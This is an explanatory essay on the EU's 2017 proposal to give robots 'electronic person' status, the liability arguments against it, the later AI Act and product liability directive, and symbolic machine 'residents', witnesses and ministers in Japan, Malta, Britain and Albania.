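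The larger weakness in the letter's argument is that nobody in the Parliament had proposed basing robots' legal status on that of humans. Delvaux compared the status to a company's, and the adopted text gave robots a duty to pay for damage but no rights. Legal systems assign rights and duties separately, as they do for rivers and temples, so a robot could owe damages without being able to marry or vote. Even the Convention does not protect only humans, since its first protocol covers the possessions of "every natural or legal person", including companies.

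Nevejans made a better version of the argument to CNN, saying that legal personality would blur the line between humans and machines and that legislators could then move step by step towards rights for robots. The history of corporations gives this some support, because American courts have extended to companies most of the constitutional rights that people have. The risk of a slow drift is a fair reason to be cautious about the word "person", but it does not show that creating an electronic person would break human rights law from the start.

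The signatories rejected the company as a model because a company has humans behind it "to represent and direct it", and a robot does not. This was a shorter version of the 2016 dilemma. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, disputes its premise in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019). Bayern argues that software can already obtain most of what a legal person has through a limited liability company, a flexible American form of business whose owners are called members.

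In this method, a founder sets up a company with herself as its only member. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. She then transfers the machine and its software to the company and resigns. The company now has no members, but it can still own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, with the program making its decisions.

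More than twenty American states base their statutes on a common model under which a company ordinarily dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern reads this as a default rule that the founder can change in the operating agreement. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, replied that courts would not tolerate the result, whatever the statutes allow. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answered that it would be hard for courts to stop it. If such a company bought a house, the seller would never have to see its operating agreement, and a court would be unlikely to give her back the house and let her keep the money because she disliked dealing with software. Lawyers also once doubted that a company could have only one member, but they now accept it. If courts did require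 members, a founder could set up two companies, make each a member of the other, and resign from both.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, found the prospect so alarming that he thought human survival might depend on rejecting it. Bayern's claim is more modest than that reaction suggests, since the company would remain subject to regulation and the state could ask a court to dissolve it. His argument also rests on a reading of statutes, not on a court ruling that accepted such a company.

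European law, which the letter was about, is less accommodating. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, compares several countries. A German limited company needs a person to found it, but it can lose its only member later, for example if it inherits its own shares. German scholars have argued about such companies since 1915. Some hold that any transaction that would produce one is void, and a few accept them permanently. Most allow them only for a transitional period before they dissolve. One of their reasons is that a company without members has nobody to make decisions, but this argument is much weaker if software can make them.

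The signatories were therefore right about how companies normally work and nearly right about German law, but wrong that a legal person must by definition have human members. Their mistake does not justify electronic personhood, because the Union has less need to create a new status for machines if company law can already accommodate them. And a founder who can put a small sum of money into a company and then walk away creates the same danger as the Tin Council.

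The last model was the trust, in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. The signatories objected that trusts are extremely complex, need specialist skills, would not settle who is liable, and still depend on a human trustee. The point about liability is sound, since a trust determines who manages money, not who must pay for an accident. The objection to the trustee is odd, because the signatories wanted a human who could be held accountable. A trustee who held money for injured patients would do much the same job as a compensation fund's manager, and Nevejans had preferred such a fund to personhood in 2016.

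Rejecting these models does not rule out a new one. The Parliament had written of a "specific legal status" and had asked in a recital whether the law needed a new category. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who thought that robots might one day merit personhood, told Gizmodo Australia that they would probably need a different form of it, partly because manufacturers can copy them in any number. He too urged governments not to hurry. The signatories' best answer is that supporters of a new category have to describe it. The Parliament had not said what an electronic person could own, who would represent it in court, or what would happen when its money ran out.

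At the Utrecht seminar, Sybe de Vries, a specialist in European law, raised a problem that the signatories had missed. He questioned whether the Union had the power to create an electronic person. It can harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market, but it would be difficult to create an entirely new civil law regime for robots on that basis.

### A care robot and 50,000 euros

The letter does not include the strongest objection to electronic personhood, that it could protect manufacturers. WKBW attributes this objection to the experts, and Darling told Gizmodo Australia that the status "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". Whether it would set the wrong incentives depends on details that a simple case can show.

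Suppose a care robot drops a patient, and her injuries cost her 50,000 euros. The robot has 20,000 euros in its own account, which its maker paid in when it sold the machine.

| Rule | Who pays | Patient receives | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability of the maker | The maker | €50,000 | €0 |
| Compulsory insurance covering the full loss | The insurer | €50,000 | €0 |
| Electronic person, with nobody else liable | The robot | €20,000 | €30,000 |
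| Electronic person, with the maker liable for the rest | The robot, then the maker | €50,000 | €0 |

Under strict liability, the patient only has to show that she suffered damage and that the robot caused it. She recovers her whole loss if the maker can pay. If the maker has gone bankrupt, she may get nothing, and 20,000 euros from the robot would be an improvement. This is the best case for an electronic person. Insurance covers the same risk better, because the policy survives the maker's bankruptcy and can be large enough for the whole loss. If it covers only 30,000 euros, the patient has to find somebody liable for the remaining 20,000 euros of her loss.

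Personhood caps the maker's liability only when the robot's duty to pay replaces the maker's and the damage exceeds the robot's money and insurance. In the table's third row both conditions hold, and the accident costs the maker no more than the 20,000 euros it had already paid in. In the last row the maker has to pay the remaining 30,000, so its liability is not capped. If the damage had been 15,000 euros, the robot could have paid it all, and the maker would have owed nothing more in either case.

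The cap also affects whether the accident happens. If the maker has sold 100 of these robots and knows that a fault will cause one such injury, repairing the fault at 300 euros per robot would cost 30,000 in all. Under strict liability the maker would repair it, because the injury would cost 50,000. If the robots are electronic persons and the maker gets back whatever is left in their accounts when they are retired, the injury would cost it only 20,000, so it would save money by not repairing the fault. This is the moral hazard that the Economic and Social Committee had in mind. Insurance can preserve the incentive to repair, since an insurer that knows about the fault would have to charge at least 500 euros more per robot, which is more than the repair costs. An insurer that does not know will charge too little, and the incentive weakens.

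The signatories did not discuss the resolution's partial safeguard, a rule against capping compensation for injuries done by machines. The rule was meant to prevent outcomes like the one in the third row, but its wording may not do so, because an empty account is not formally a limit on compensation. If the robot had flooded her flat instead, the rule would not have helped her, because it excludes damage to property. In 2016 Nevejans had fully supported an earlier version without that exception.

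### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered in a press release on 13 April, insisting that the Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to examine the consequences of a legal status. She said the critics had read only part of her report, which surprised her because she understood that some of them had contributed to the work behind it. She preferred a "risk management" approach, under which the person best placed to prevent the risk is liable.

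Delvaux was right about the text. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) also concluded that she had wanted to open a discussion about liability and had not presented electronic personality as the best solution. The critics had some excuse. A parliament that asks for a study of an idea gives it legitimacy, and a legal status under consideration is easier to stop before officials draft a law. Delvaux's first draft had also been much bolder than the resolution, which gave anyone who had followed the proposal since 2016 reason to be suspicious.

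Her surprise about the contributors is less understandable. She did not name them in the press release, but the obvious one is Nevejans, who had contributed a study arguing against electronic persons. By signing the letter, Nevejans was repeating advice that the committee had commissioned but not followed.

The preference Delvaux stated in 2018 was also partly new, since her own draft had made strict liability the rule. Under strict liability, the patient with the care robot has a claim once she has shown that the robot dropped her. Under risk management, somebody must first decide who could best have prevented the fall, which might be the maker, the care home that skipped a service, or the nurse who ignored a warning light. This sensibly puts the cost on whoever could have avoided it, but the patient may have to wait while they blame one another. Delvaux's compulsory insurance would shorten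 the wait if the insurer had to pay first and argue about liability afterwards.

Six days later, in the Leaders League interview, she was more open about the objections. She still blamed part of the criticism on people who thought a robot would be treated like a human being. But she reported, without disputing it, the warning from consumer associations and experts that companies might no longer answer for their products and take bigger risks. She also said that "a robot is and will remain a machine".

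By then she was more disappointed with the Commission than with the signatories. She had wanted it to propose a law before the Parliament's term ended the following year. She expected it to do nothing apart from an announcement due on 25 April.

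## What European law did with the idea of electronic persons

On 25 April 2018 the Commission made the announcement that Mady Delvaux was waiting for, and it did not mention electronic persons. Nor is there any mention of them in what is known of the replies the Commission sent to the Parliament in 2017, a year before Nathalie Nevejans wrote her letter.

### A proposal without a sponsor

The Commission first replied in the plenary debate of 15 February 2017, the day before the vote. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, told members that EU law already applied to robots, and listed rules on machinery, product safety, drones and personal data. The Commission was already consulting on liability for autonomous systems and evaluating the product liability directive. Moedas wanted more consultation before drawing conclusions about new laws. His opening speech, as the European Parliament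 (2017) recorded it, does not mention electronic persons.

Delvaux, the rapporteur, did not mention electronic persons in her opening speech. She named two options for compensating victims, strict liability and risk management, and said that robots were not human beings. Other members spoke against the idea. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who later became her country's prime minister, argued that people could not be active consumers of robots if lawmakers shifted all the responsibility onto robots or manufacturers. She made the same objection to strict liability. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called electronic persons "pure science fiction". Members nevertheless kept the clause in the next day's vote.

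The Commission formally answered on 16 May 2017, the last day of its three-month deadline. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, it planned to assess how far the product liability directive could cover advanced robots, and to consider holding liable whoever creates a risk or is best placed to manage it. It turned down the Parliament's request for a European robotics agency and offered a high-level advisory body instead. The summary lists no plan for electronic persons. This is consistent with the speech, but it is weaker evidence because a summary can leave things out.

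The Commission's ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, did not support the idea either. On 9 March 2018, four weeks before the date on Nevejans's letter, they issued their *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), in which they objected to the word "autonomous". In philosophy, autonomy is a person's capacity to choose the rules they live by. The advisers argued that no machine has this capacity, so none can have the moral standing of a person. They added that nobody can shift moral responsibility to a machine, and they defined that responsibility to include the duty to pay for damage.

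That last step is the doubtful one, since a company can owe damages without having moral standing. The advisers did not discuss paragraph 59(f), and mentioned Delvaux's report only as a sign that Europe lacked a common approach. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), a paper that proposes a new form of legal personhood for AI, attributes the failure of the 2017 idea to practical worries about accountability and feasibility, not philosophical objections. This describes the lawyers' objections well, but not those of the Commission's ethics advisers.

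### The strategy of April 2018

*Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, the Commission's strategy, covers the Parliament's robotics resolution in half a sentence, calling its recommendations "wide-ranging". Much of the strategy is about money and skills. It aimed to raise public and private spending on AI research from an estimated 4 to 5 billion euros a year to at least 20 billion in total by the end of 2020.

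The Commission promised guidance on the product liability directive and a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules, both by the middle of 2019, with help from an expert group. It also wrote that people should know whether they are communicating with a machine or a human.

At the launch, a journalist asked Andrus Ansip, the commissioner for the digital single market, whether robots would take over in Brussels and have human rights. Ansip replied that a robot was cleaning his flat at that moment and that he did not think his vacuum cleaner needed human rights, according to Euronews' *I won't be replaced by robot vacuum cleaner, quips EU commissioner* (2018). The Parliament had not asked for robots to have human rights. In *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018), the European consumer organisation BEUC regretted that the Commission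 had made no clear commitment to update the rules on safety and liability.

The omission did not formally close the question. Maastricht University's law blog described the strategy as a possible "blocking wall" against further discussion of electronic personhood, "at least for now". Delvaux herself was no longer sure about the idea. *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (Delcker, 2018) reports that she told a reporter that month that the Parliament might conclude "at the end of the day" that it was not a good one. She still thought that current law could not deal with machines that learn, and wanted all the options considered.

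### The expert groups' answers

Two groups of advisers took up the question in 2019. The first was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people from companies, universities and civil society whom the Commission had appointed in June 2018. A year later, one of its recommendations was to "refrain from establishing legal personality for AI systems or robots". ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists this between advice against unjustified biometric tracking and advice to restrict automated lethal weapons, which suggests that the group saw legal personality as a serious danger. ALLAI is a Dutch organisation that Catelijne Muller founded with two other members of the group. As rapporteur for the Economic and Social Committee, she had insisted in 2017 that machines remain machines.

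The second was the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Its sixteen-member panel on new technologies, mostly lawyers, published a report in November 2019 that gave the fullest official reasons for rejecting the idea.

They conceded to supporters of electronic personhood that legal personality need not bring all the rights of a human being, or even of a company, and could in theory consist of duties alone. But a robot with duties and no property could not pay damages to a victim. Somebody would have to give it money, and the law would have to let it own and acquire property and settle how it enters into transactions.

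The experts considered the example of a driverless car that is liable in place of its operator. If the car has enough money or insurance to pay what victims would get under the existing rules, its legal personality is a formality. If it does not, its personality caps liability, and victims will try to claim from whoever benefits from the car, much as creditors try to claim from the owners of a failed company. The experts called this "piercing the electronic veil".

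The argument is strong on compensation, though it omits the convenience of suing one defendant. More generally, the experts held that harm from even fully autonomous technology can usually be traced to risks that an existing person or company is responsible for. Where it cannot, they preferred making new rules for people to creating a new kind of legal person.

They limited this finding to liability and took no position on company law questions, such as whether an AI could sit on a board of directors. The finding therefore did not settle the Parliament's other concern, contracts made by machines.

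They proposed holding the operator liable instead of an electronic person. The operator is whoever controls the risk of a technology and benefits from its use. A delivery robot may have two operators, the firm that sends it out and the company that keeps updating its software. Where the robot could typically cause significant harm in public places, the operator with more control over the risk should be strictly liable. In one of the report's illustrations, a malfunctioning sensor sends a factory's transport robot into the street, where it hits a passer-by, who should be able to claim compensation from the factory without proving that anyone was careless.

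The experts kept part of the Parliament's proposal for a compensation fund. They saw no need for a new kind of fund if the liability rules work. But they said that wherever the law makes insurance compulsory, a fund should cover damage by uninsured or unidentified machines, modelled on the one for motor accidents. As they noted, the Parliament had asked for this in option (b). They did not adopt the Parliament's idea of letting contributors to a fund limit their liability.

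In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Bertolini and Episcopo criticised the "radical exclusion" of electronic personhood as a way of dealing with liability. Bertolini had a stake in the matter, since Delvaux had credited him and one other lawyer with the idea. The criticism was fair to the extent that the experts examined personhood mainly as a replacement for the operator's liability rather than as an addition to it.

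In January 2020, shortly before the experts were due to present their report to the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Agence Europe wrote in *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* that the Commission "may well turn a deaf ear" to the previous Parliament's call.

### Parliament reverses itself

The new Parliament also rejected the idea. On 20 October 2020 it adopted three resolutions on AI, covering ethics, liability and intellectual property. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted the one on civil liability, which passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In it, members wrote that harm involving AI is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, so it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". In the resolution on intellectual property, they called personality for AI inappropriate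 because of its effect on incentives for human creators.

The members attached a draft law, which they had not done in 2017. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Other operators would be liable only for fault, but they would have to prove that they had taken care. The members opposed a publicly funded European compensation scheme to fill gaps in insurance.

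The draft also capped what operators would pay, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 rule against limiting compensation for injuries. An operator would have paid at most 2 million euros for death or injury from a single operation of a high-risk system, and several victims would have shared that sum in proportion to their losses. If a driverless bus injured four people who each lost a million euros, each would have received 500,000 from the operator. Members thus proposed limiting the operator's strict liability without creating an electronic person, although limited liability was the feature that critics feared most in electronic persons. The four passengers could still have sued the manufacturer for a defect, so the cap was less severe than one that replaced every other claim.

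Some scholars thought that members had rejected a useful tool. Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul de Hert argued in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* (2020) that the Parliament "got it wrong", and asked when lawmakers should write new law instead of amending existing law. That is a fair question, but by 2020 nobody had answered the older question of whose money an electronic person would hold.

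### Estonia's kratt

Estonia had its own version of the debate. In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant that a farmer builds from hay and household tools and brings to life through a bargain with the devil. It steals for its master and turns on him if he leaves it idle. Officials adopted the word for AI systems, and journalists called the planned legislation the "kratt law".

In October 2017, about two weeks before Saudi Arabia announced Sophia's citizenship, Bloomberg reported that Estonia's economy ministry was considering a status of "robot-agent" for AI, somewhere between a separate legal person and a piece of property. Estonia was interested partly because it was testing self-driving vehicles on its roads and had built much of its government online. Like the European Parliament, but on a smaller scale, its officials had asked who is responsible for a machine that acts without direct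 instructions.

In May 2019 an expert group reported that kratts were tools and would remain so for the foreseeable future. It reasoned that they carried out tasks people set and expressed people's intentions, directly or indirectly, so their acts legally belonged to the agency or company that used them. The group recommended small changes to existing statutes and no separate legal status for kratts. In 2020 the justice ministry consulted on narrower rules about the effects of algorithms. By then the European Commission was preparing rules for the whole Union. The government kept the word "kratt" in the name of its virtual assistant, Bürokratt.

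Estonian officials began with some sympathy for the idea of electronic persons and dropped it after looking at how it would work. The experts had certainly heard of the quarrel over it, but the officials' stated reason, that a kratt acts for its user, concerns agency in private law and does not depend on anyone's protest.

### Risk instead of status: the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024. Its drafters based the rules on what people want to use a machine for and how much harm that could do, rather than on what kind of thing the machine is.

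The Act sorts uses of AI roughly into four groups. A few uses are illegal, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability in ways likely to cause serious harm. High-risk uses are legal under conditions. They include software that ranks job applicants, decides on welfare benefits or works as a safety component in certain regulated products. A third group, which includes chatbots, carries duties of openness towards the people who encounter them. Most other uses, probably including Ansip's vacuum cleaner, carry almost no specific obligations.

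A machine can fall into more than one of these categories. A care robot is high-risk if its AI performs a safety function that needs outside certification, and if it also chats with its patient, the duty of openness applies too. These duties fall on the people, companies or public bodies that develop the system (providers), use it (deployers), import it or distribute it. The robot itself has no legal duties.

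The rules are taking effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Under the 2024 text, most of the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on those two dates in May 2026.

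A company that breaks the Act can face a large fine, but the money goes into public funds. The Act does not compensate victims, so they have to seek damages under other laws.

### Software as a product

The main relevant law is now the 2024 product liability directive. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

Under the old directive, lawyers argued for decades about whether software was a product, especially when it did not come on a disk or inside a machine. The new definition explicitly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The rules exempt free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a business, and mere information, such as the text of an e-book, is not a product.

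The change matters most for the patient whose care robot dropped her. If the robot was safe when it left the factory but an update eight months later made it dangerous, the maker could argue under the 1985 rules that the defect did not exist when it supplied the machine. Under the new rules, that defence fails if the maker controlled the update or did not supply a safety update it should have. A court must also consider the robot's ability to keep learning after the sale when judging whether it was defective.

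The patient's claim also becomes easier to prove. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence such as the robot's logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If the technology is so complex that she faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, the court can presume either or both, provided that she shows they are likely. The legislators also abolished the old 500-euro threshold for property damage and member states' right to cap a producer's total liability for identical defects.

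Much of this resembles the liability experts' 2019 findings, which recommended liability for updates and a presumption against makers who withhold logs. The experts also wanted to drop the defence that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but the directive keeps it and lets member states remove it.

If the robot's maker is bankrupt, the patient may still get nothing, although she can sue the importer if the maker is outside the Union. Member states may use or set up compensation schemes for such cases but do not have to, and the directive does not require anyone to carry insurance. The legislators thus left national governments to deal with the situation that best supports the argument for electronic persons.

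### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. If a recruitment program wrongly rejects an applicant, she loses a chance of a job. That is not damage under the product liability rules, so she has to sue the employer or the developer under national law. The proposed directive would have let her ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If she proved that the defendant had broken a relevant duty, the court would in certain cases have presumed that the breach caused the program's output.

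The Commission had not proposed the strict liability or compulsory insurance that the Parliament wanted, and had left those questions to a later review. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw even this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Voss, who was steering the text through the Parliament, objected strongly. The applicant can still use national laws against discrimination, which often ease the burden of proof, but those laws do not help her if the program was bad but not biased.

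The liability gap that members of the European Parliament described in 2017 is now narrower for injuries but largely unchanged for other losses. Lawmakers closed part of it through an existing rule, the producer's strict liability, and abandoned efforts to close the rest.

### Which of the 2017 concerns became law

| Concern or request in the 2017 resolution | Binding EU law by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
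| Reasons for decisions that affect a person's life | A right to an explanation for some decisions based on high-risk systems |
| A "black box" in advanced robots | Automatic logs in high-risk systems |
| Human control over intelligent machines | High-risk systems must let a person oversee and interrupt them |
| Discrimination | Checks for bias in the data behind high-risk systems |
| Safety of robots | The AI Act, and a machinery regulation that applies from January 2027 |
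| Vulnerable people who grow attached to robots | A ban on exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, where serious harm is likely |
| Producers' liability for machines that learn | The 2024 product liability directive |
| A register of individual robots | None; a public database lists many high-risk systems by type |
| Compensation fund | None; member states may set up schemes |
| Compulsory insurance for robots | None specific to robots; motor insurance still covers cars |
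| Electronic persons | None |

The Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems in the first four rows. Some are also narrower than members asked for. The right to an explanation, for example, covers only certain high-risk uses. The rule on human control does mention a "stop" button, so a European regulation now includes a version of the kill switch that amused newspapers in January 2017.

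Almost everything in the upper part of the table is a duty on a company. The proposals that failed would have attached money or status to the machine, or made industry pay into a shared fund. The database keeps the Parliament's idea of a register but not its purpose, which was to lead victims to a fund. The 2017 resolution did not necessarily cause the parts that succeeded. Transparency, bias and safety were on every list of AI principles by 2019, and the AI Act's recitals attribute the Parliament's request for ethical principles to a resolution of October 2020.

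### Did the letter kill the idea?

The letter is unlikely to have changed the strategy, because it became public around 12 April 2018, only thirteen days before the Commission published the strategy. Officials can hardly have started the separate staff paper on liability that came with it in that time, and drafts normally spend much of the last two weeks circulating among the Commission's departments. Twenty-four member states and Norway had already signed a declaration of cooperation on AI on 10 April. Officials may have seen the letter earlier, since Nevejans was gathering signatures before she published it. But she told her colleagues only that the strategy "could include" legal personality, which was a fear and not a report of what a draft contained.

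The omission of electronic persons proves little by itself, because a final text doesn't show what was deleted from earlier drafts. It is stronger evidence alongside the Commission's similar behavior since February 2017. Only a March 2018 draft that included electronic persons would show that the signatories had changed the Commission's mind.

The letter had a better chance of influencing the advisers of 2019, because Raja Chatila, one of its best-known signatories, sat on the high-level group that advised against legal personality. But Muller, who had taken her position a year before the letter, was also a member. COMECE's *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges?* points out that the group's text matched what the Catholic bishops' organisation had suggested in April 2017. Since several campaigners could claim credit for the same recommendation, probably none of them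 was indispensable.

Nevejans was not a member of the liability group, but its report cites the open letter in a footnote, as evidence that the Parliament's proposal had "proved highly controversial". To support their own reasoning, the experts cited four academic works, three of them by members of the group.

The main effect of the experts' letter of April 2018 was probably to make the idea embarrassing. Politicians had been able to suggest electronic persons as one option among six, but now they had to answer more than 150 named experts. The list of signatories kept growing, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), which discusses the letter under the heading "The Unpopularity Problem", puts it at 285. That unpopularity may help to explain why the Parliament said in two resolutions in 2020 that it did not want electronic persons, although nobody was still proposing them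 to it. The change of members and of rapporteur after the 2019 election, together with the liability experts' report, would explain the resolutions nearly as well.

Even without the letter, the Commission would most likely have reviewed the product liability directive, as it was already doing when Moedas spoke, and its experts would still have asked where a robot would get the money to pay compensation. Electronic persons might have remained an option in consultation papers for a few more years. The idea still appears in the literature. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* would give an AI legal personality inside a holding company, under human oversight, and leave humans ultimately liable. That meets the objection about manufacturers but gives up the limit on liability, so for compensation the arrangement works like an ordinary company.

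## Machines as residents, witnesses and ministers

Between 2017 and 2025, a Tokyo ward, two British parliamentary committees and the Albanian prime minister each gave a machine a title without giving it legal status, and Malta's government said it would look into going further. None of them created anything like the electronic person the European Parliament had asked about.

### A seven-year-old resident in Tokyo

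On 4 November 2017, ten days after the Saudi announcement about Sophia, Tokyo's Shibuya ward issued a resident's certificate to a chatbot called Shibuya Mirai ("mirai" means "future"). The chatbot played a seven-year-old boy who liked taking photographs, and people messaged it on the app Line. It ran on technology that Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary had developed for an earlier chatbot, so software composed the replies within a character that adults had designed. The ward hoped the chatbot would make local government more approachable and encourage residents to share their opinions.

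Chesterman counts this residency among the publicity stunts of 2017. It was a modest stunt with local precedents. The certificate was honorary and did not put Shibuya Mirai on the statutory register that determines where people vote and pay local taxes. In 2003 the city of Niiza had issued a similar certificate to Astro Boy, a cartoon robot, and a ward in Yokohama had issued one to Tama-chan, a seal that had turned up in local rivers. Foreign residents painted whiskers on their faces and protested against the seal's certificate, because the law then kept them off the statutory register. Critics of Sophia's citizenship later drew the same contrast between honouring a novelty and excluding people. Shibuya Mirai's residency seems to have met no comparable protest, and it led to no law.

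### Malta's test for robots

In November 2018 Malta's government announced that it would explore a citizenship test for robots as part of its work on a national AI strategy. Silvio Schembri, the junior minister for the digital economy, was in charge of the strategy, which a government task force was to draft. The government's partner for the test was SingularityNET, which was building an online marketplace for AI services. Its chief executive, Ben Goertzel, had also been Sophia's chief scientist, so the second proposal for a robot citizen involved someone who had worked on the first.

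Malta had commercial reasons to make such an announcement. It had just passed three laws to attract blockchain companies and was presenting itself as a place that would regulate new technology early. It had also sold citizenship to wealthy foreigners since 2014, a scheme that the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled illegal in April 2025.

The government did not explain what the test would measure. Tests for human applicants usually cover language, history and institutions, and a chatbot with a good database could pass them. They do not check abilities that states assume human applicants have, such as living somewhere, keeping an oath and serving a prison sentence. No robot in 2018 could have passed a test of those abilities, and without them the test would have measured only how well a programmer had prepared the machine.

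Granting a robot Maltese citizenship would also have affected other countries. Under the European Union's treaties, every national of a member state is also a citizen of the Union, with rights to move between member states and to vote in local and European elections. A robot with real Maltese nationality could have claimed these rights in France or Germany. Saudi Arabia's gesture created no such problem for its neighbours.

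The task force published the final strategy, *Malta: The Ultimate AI Launchpad*, in October 2019. Its main themes were investment, the use of AI by public services and companies, education, and an ethical and legal framework. Its measures do not include the citizenship test. The closest remaining measure was a certification programme under the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, through which a developer could have an AI system examined and approved. The certificate covers a product, for which the developer remains responsible.

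No campaign seems to have been needed to stop the test. The plan was only to explore the idea, without a budget or a bill, and it lapsed once officials had to write down actions that a ministry could carry out. By then the Commission's high-level expert group had also advised against legal personality for AI. This may have influenced the Maltese task force, which based its ethical framework on the group's earlier guidelines, but the idea had been poorly developed from the start.

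### Two robots at Westminster

Select committees of the British Parliament are cross-party groups of members that investigate particular subjects. They can send for "persons, papers and records". They normally question people, but two committees have put a robot at the witness table.

The House of Commons Education Committee heard evidence from a robot on 16 October 2018, during an inquiry into how schools and universities should prepare people for AI and automation. The robot was Pepper, a wheeled humanoid about 1.2 metres tall, which Middlesex University used for teaching and research, including a project on the care of older people. The committee's invitation was the only legal basis for Pepper's appearance. People from the university accompanied the robot and also gave evidence.

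Pepper greeted the chair, introduced itself and gave short answers that people at the university had prepared. One answer was that robots would have an important part to play but people's soft skills would always be necessary. This is a reasonable opinion, but it belonged to whoever wrote it, and that person could have explained it to the committee. A robot with prepared answers cannot deal with unexpected follow-up questions, and the chance to ask them is the main advantage of a hearing over a letter.

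Robert Halfon, the Conservative member who chaired the committee, had defended the invitation in advance, saying that this was not a demonstration of an electronic toy and that it would show the potential of robotics and its effect on skills. He was right that it was relevant to skills, because students who can program a robot are good evidence of what a university teaches, but they could have shown this without the pretence of an interview. The technology site The Verge saw the invitation as a bid for attention, and the hearing did attract far more coverage than an education inquiry usually gets.

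The committee does not appear to have published a report on the inquiry before the December 2019 general election ended its work, and no legislation followed from Pepper's evidence.

The second robot was Ai-Da, which has a woman's face and a mechanical arm that draws and paints. Aidan Meller, an Oxford art dealer, had commissioned it and exhibited it as an artist. On 11 October 2022 it appeared with him before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was investigating the future of the creative industries.

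Before the questions began, the chair, Baroness Stowell, told Meller that Ai-Da was not a witness in its own right and did not have the same status as a human, and that he, as its creator, was ultimately responsible for its statements. Someone who deliberately misleads a committee can be in contempt of Parliament, and someone who lies to it under oath commits a crime. Neither rule can deter a machine, so if the robot had been the witness, nobody would have been answerable for false evidence. Stowell avoided this problem by identifying the human responsible, as the Commission's liability experts had proposed for accidents.

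Ai-Da's answers were produced differently from Pepper's. Meller explained that they came from an AI language model, and that the committee had supplied its questions beforehand because this gave better results. The team had therefore not written the replies line by line, but it could have run the model several times and kept the answers it liked, and members had no way to tell whether it had. One answer was that the robot was not alive but could still create art. Partway through the session the robot stopped working, and Meller put sunglasses on it while he restarted it, explaining that it sometimes pulled strange faces.

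The committee published its report, *At risk: our creative future*, in January 2023. The robot's appearance got the headlines, but none of the recommendations, which cover matters such as skills, tax relief for research, and copyright, depends on what it said. In its most consequential recommendation, the committee urged the government to pause its plan to let companies copy protected works to train AI systems without the owners' permission. This gave the human witnesses' complaints about AI a path into policy. In February 2023 a minister told the Commons that the plan would not go ahead. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders had also lobbied hard against it, so the committee was one of many groups pressing the government to reconsider.

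### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025, after his Socialist Party had won its fourth election in a row, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI system whose name means "sun". It was to oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work. Rama had talked during the summer about a digital minister and even a future AI prime minister, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, but few people expected him to act so soon.

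Procurement was a politically sensitive choice. The European Union had repeatedly criticised corruption in Albanian tenders, and the Socialists had promised voters that Albania would join within five years. The mayor of the capital, Tirana, a former close associate of Rama, had been in pretrial detention for months on suspicion of corruption in public contracts. Rama promised that tenders under Diella would be "100% incorruptible".

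| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The actor Anila Bisha agrees to lend her face and voice to a government chatbot |
| 12 January 2025 | Diella starts work as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal |
| 11 September 2025 | Rama presents Diella as a minister |
| 15 September 2025 | The president approves a cabinet without Diella |
| 18 September 2025 | Parliament watches a speech by Diella on screen |
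| December 2025 | A court orders house arrest and other measures against officials of the agency that runs Diella |
| February 2026 | Bisha's lawsuit over her face and voice reaches court |
| November 2026 | Diella presents a procurement reform in a video |

### The decree and the constitution

The legal act behind Diella is one sentence in a presidential decree. According to The Independent, the decree that gave Rama his mandate as prime minister also made him responsible for "the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister. AI World dates the decree to 12 September and places the sentence in Article 2, while Tirana Times (2025) places it in Article 3. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) also quotes Article 2, but connects it with the approval of the cabinet three days later. The accounts agree that the sentence makes Rama answerable for the system.

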